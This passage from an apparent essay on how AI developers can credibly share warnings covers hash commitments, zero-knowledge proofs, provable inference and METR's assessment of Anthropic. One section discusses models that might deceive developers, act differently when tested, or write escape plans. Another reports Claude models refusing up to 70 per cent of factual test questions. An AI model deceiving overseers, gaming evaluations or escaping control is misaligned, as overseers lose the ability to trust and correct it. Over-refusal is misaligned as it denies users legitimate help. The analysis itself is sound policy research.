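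| Confidential channel | Nothing, unless the sender supplies evidence | Everything the sender shares, to everyone in the channel | The sender's honesty |

### Hash commitments

In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a string of scrambled letters, which he later rearranged into a Latin sentence saying that Saturn looked like three bodies. This let him show that he had made the discovery first without telling competitors what it was. But the same letters can make more than one sentence, and Johannes Kepler turned them into a clumsy verse about Mars having two moons.

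A hash commitment does the same job more reliably. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a number of 256 bits. Anyone can compute the number in an instant, but nobody knows how to work back from it to the text, or how to find two texts that share a number. To commit to a text, a developer:

- adds a long random number to the text and keeps both secret;
- computes the hash of the two together and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date;
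- later publishes the text and the random number, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

If the hash of the revealed text matches the one published earlier, the developer must have had the text by the earlier date, though the text may still be wrong. The developer could also have published hashes of many texts and revealed only the one that turned out to be right. For example, 1,024 hashes are enough to cover every combination of ten yes-or-no predictions. A developer can address this concern by promising to reveal, by a fixed date, every text whose hash it has published.

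When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most of the software flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so the company published hashes of documents describing some of them. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Until then, readers had to take Anthropic's word that the documents described real flaws.

Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Cardano, was one of the people Anthropic had briefed on its lattice results. At the end of November he tweeted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. This commitment failed because Michael DeBono used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable to recover the title, as Aaronson put it, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be". Their tweets were about ten and a half hours apart, according to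 the posting times encoded in the tweets' identification numbers.

The title was 16 words long. It began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices" and then named a second, more specialised family of lattices. Nobody could have found it by trying random words, but mathematicians build titles from standard phrases, which a language model is good at listing. If someone divided a title into six parts and collected 30 plausible phrases for each, there would be 30⁶, or about 730 million, possible titles. A single graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so it could test them all in under a second.

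A secret random number of 128 bits would have prevented this, because DeBono would have had to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for every title on his list. All the world's bitcoin mining machines together compute roughly 10²¹ hashes a second and would need about ten billion years to try them all for one title.

Hoskinson's mistake did little harm, because Anthropic published the paper later the same day. It would have been much worse if he had committed to a short answer from a small set. For example, only a few public-key algorithms are in wide use, so anyone could identify a broken one from a bare hash of its name by trying each name by hand.

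Even a sound commitment gives a rival little reason to act before the sender opens it. It is more useful for showing who made a discovery first. In 1939, a commitment would have let Joliot withhold his fission results and claim credit later without having to trust a journal editor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. Then he shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, so she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Ben is sure that the balls are different colours, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

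Modern proofs replace Ben's choices with values computed from a hash function, so Anna can publish one file that anyone can check. They can also show that a computer program produced a particular result. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone can prove that the program's answer was 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

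Google used this kind of proof on 31 March 2026 to support a warning about elliptic curves. It had designed two quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) that would break a 256-bit curve with far fewer resources than earlier designs. Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (quantum bits), about a twentieth of the previous requirement, could run either circuit in a few minutes. Google consulted the US government and kept the circuits secret. But it worried that unsupported claims about breaking cryptocurrencies could themselves do damage, because a currency depends on public confidence.

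Google's proof worked as follows:

- Google wrote a program that simulates a quantum circuit on an ordinary computer.
- It gave the program its secret circuit and ran it on 9,024 random inputs. The program stopped with an error if the circuit ever gave a wrong answer.
- The program also checked that the circuit stayed within stated limits, such as 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates (a particularly expensive operation).
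- Google published the program and a short proof that it had finished without an error.

A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about a one in 8,000 chance of passing all the tests. But the program tested only the addition of two points on the curve, which the full attack repeats many times. The figure of a few minutes also depends on Google's assumptions about future hardware, which the proof did not cover.

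Two weeks later Trail of Bits published its own proof, for a circuit that apparently needed no Toffoli gates. Google's checking program accepted it, but the circuit really used about six million. Each instruction in a circuit carries a code from 0 to 17, and the program didn't check that the codes were in that range. By using codes outside it, Trail of Bits made the program carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. A second bug allowed the circuit to erase qubits in a way that no quantum computer can. If a cheat had reported a believable number instead of zero, nobody could have told the proof from a genuine one.

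Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. But they show that a receiver has to trust the software behind a proof. Trail of Bits wrote that zero-knowledge systems move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Google's proof also used Groth16, a format whose security depends on elliptic curves. That was reasonable for a warning about machines that nobody has built yet, but it would be a poor choice for someone who claimed to have already broken such curves, because they could use the attack to forge the proof.

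The proof didn't keep the circuits secret for long either. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported on 2 June that other researchers had matched and beaten them within about two months. The proof itself leaked nothing, but the claim it supported gave competitors an exact target and assured them that someone had reached it. They could also work out where to look. Trail of Bits pointed out that division used the most resources in earlier circuits, so Google had probably improved that step. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide the claim it proves, and a warning nearly always has to include a claim.

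Symbolic Software (2026) called Google's approach a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem with "no good precedent". Someone with an attack that works today could prove it more simply, without revealing how it works, by breaking a new key that the rival generated.

### Why dangerous AI behaviour is hard to prove

A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that a program can check, such as "This circuit uses fewer than 1,200 qubits." The claim "This model would deceive its developers if it had the chance" doesn't qualify, because someone has to decide what counts as deception, which situations to test, and whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

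Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that addresses part of this problem by proving that a particular model wrote a particular reply while keeping the model's weights secret. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

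FlashProve requires a lot of computing, but not a prohibitive amount. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving a reply takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it normally. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. One processor handles about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second, so it can prove a 1,000-token conversation in about nine seconds and 10,000 such conversations in about a day.

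With a system like this, a developer could prove to a rival that its secret model had written out a plan to escape. The rival would know the developer had not made up the text, but the developer might have trained the model to write it or picked the one alarming reply out of a million. The rival could rule out selective reporting by choosing 10,000 prompts itself and asking for proof of every reply. But it would then see all the replies and could train its own model on them. It would also still have to judge whether a model that writes about escaping would actually try.

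### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A developer may do better to show its evidence to an evaluator the rival trusts, because people can weigh evidence that no program can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed example so far. The danger in that case was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which would leave less time to make each new model safe.

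Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

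METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. On METR's main measure, a scale that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

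Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without such disclosures, readers could not tell whether a conclusion had weak evidence or strong evidence that had been redacted.

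A rival can conclude that a competent group saw the data and believed it. METR's agreement is more believable because it has been willing to disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own forecast.

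But the rival cannot check how METR interpreted the hidden evidence, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to come back, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

A rival learned that a leading developer had roughly doubled its pace and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, which is existence information. Mowshowitz notes that METR also reported finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, while Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. That analysis would have been much more useful than the headline figure to a rival trying to copy the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the published estimates that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress.

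METR also caught a case of selective reporting. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

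Outsiders could then draw their own conclusions. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026), she compared the public version with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

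An evaluator that collects secrets from several developers is also an attractive target for thieves. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models. A thief who obtained the redacted evidence would have had the information Anthropic wanted to keep from its competitors.

Evaluators also need to be ready before a crisis. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, which would be too long for a warning about an imminent danger. CIRG could assess the lattice results on the day they came out only because its members had a two-week head start.

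### Telling rivals in confidence

The simplest alternative to a hint is to tell the rival everything it needs to know under a promise of secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about exploitable flaws in AI systems, threats such as attempts to break into those systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

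If a member of the forum finds that its model gives useful help with biological weapons, it can describe the test to the other members, who can ask questions and run it on their own models. The test would serve as evidence, and the member would not need to explain how it had trained the model. But the forum's exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies report their most alarming results or only those that do them no harm.

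Antitrust law limits what AI developers can tell one another. Competitors cannot legally agree to restrict what they sell, and a court might not excuse them for doing it for safety. A developer can probably tell the others that a training method taught its model to hide its reasoning. But if it also offers to delay its next model provided they delay theirs, it may be proposing an illegal agreement. Even a model's planned release date is sensitive, because competitors could use it to coordinate.

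American authorities have dealt with part of this problem. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and a 2015 act of Congress explicitly protected it. Neither was written with dangerous AI capabilities in mind. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to exchange signs that Chinese companies were copying their models, but that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting how much they shared. Companies that hesitate to share information about a threat to their own profits will probably also hesitate to give a warning that mainly helps a competitor.

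Confidential channels also become less secure as they grow. If each person who knows a secret has a 2 per cent chance of passing it on, the chance that it stays secret is about 67 per cent with 20 people and less than 2 per cent with 200. A forum of six large companies can quickly reach 200 people once safety teams, lawyers and executives all need to know.

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open arrangement. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks. It also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in many tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions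 in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Each company had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models, so its praise was more convincing than its criticism. The exchange could be this open because all the models were already on sale, and testing them revealed nothing about how either company had trained them. It would be much harder with an unreleased model, because a developer would have to let its closest competitor use its best system. The competitor could learn what the system could do and perhaps train on its answers. The two companies did not trust each other enough for that. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

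A government can pass on a warning without identifying the sender. A developer reports the danger to an agency, which checks it and then tells other companies what to avoid. If two developers independently report the same danger, as could have happened with the encryption weaknesses of 2026, the agency would also know that a third might soon find it.

But an agency may have its own use for a dangerous discovery. American officials have a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a software company about a flaw or keep it for espionage. The NSA exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. It warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tools, and in May 2017 criminals used one of those tools to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A government also has trouble convincing a foreign rival. A Chinese developer, for example, has little reason to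 believe an American intelligence agency that tells it to abandon a promising method.

### When silence looks suspicious

With all of these methods the sender chooses what to reveal, so the receiver has to wonder what was left out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller often gains nothing by keeping quiet. A seller who can prove that its goods are excellent will do so, and buyers therefore assume that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide.

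For a warning, the "good news" is whatever the sender wants the rival to believe. Suppose a developer has discovered something whose danger lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. It wants its rival to be as cautious as possible, and it can prove the true figure without giving anything up. If the rival treated any discovery without proof as average, at 50, every developer with a figure above 50 would prove it. The unproved discoveries would then average only 25, so developers above 25 would offer proof too, and so on down the scale. In the end, the rival can treat any warning without proof as empty.

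This breaks down if the proof is itself dangerous. Suppose that above 80 the evidence would teach the rival how to reproduce the discovery, so no responsible developer releases it. Developers with very little to report can now hide among those with the worst discoveries, since neither group offers proof. Let s be the danger that the rival assumes when it sees no proof. Developers below s keep quiet, because proof would make the rival less cautious, and developers between s and 80 prove their figure. In equilibrium, s has to equal the average danger among everyone who offers no proof:

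s = (s²/2 + 1,800) / (s + 20)

Developers between 0 and s contribute s²/2, and those between 80 and 100 contribute 1,800. The solution is s ≈ 43. A rival is therefore less cautious toward a developer with a discovery of 95 than toward one that can prove a discovery of 60. This is reasonable, because about two-thirds of the developers that offer no proof have found something below 43.

The developer with the 95 cannot convince its rival by saying that its evidence is too dangerous to show, because a developer with a 10 can say the same. It could give up something valuable, such as several months of training, to show that its warning is sincere. Or it could show the evidence to an evaluator, who would confirm the figure and publish nothing else. If an evaluator that both sides trust is available, a developer can no longer cite the danger of publication as a reason to offer no proof, and the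 rival can reasonably go back to doubting anyone who refuses an inspection. But if evaluators can be hacked or take months to reach a verdict, even an honest developer with a terrible discovery may keep it to itself.
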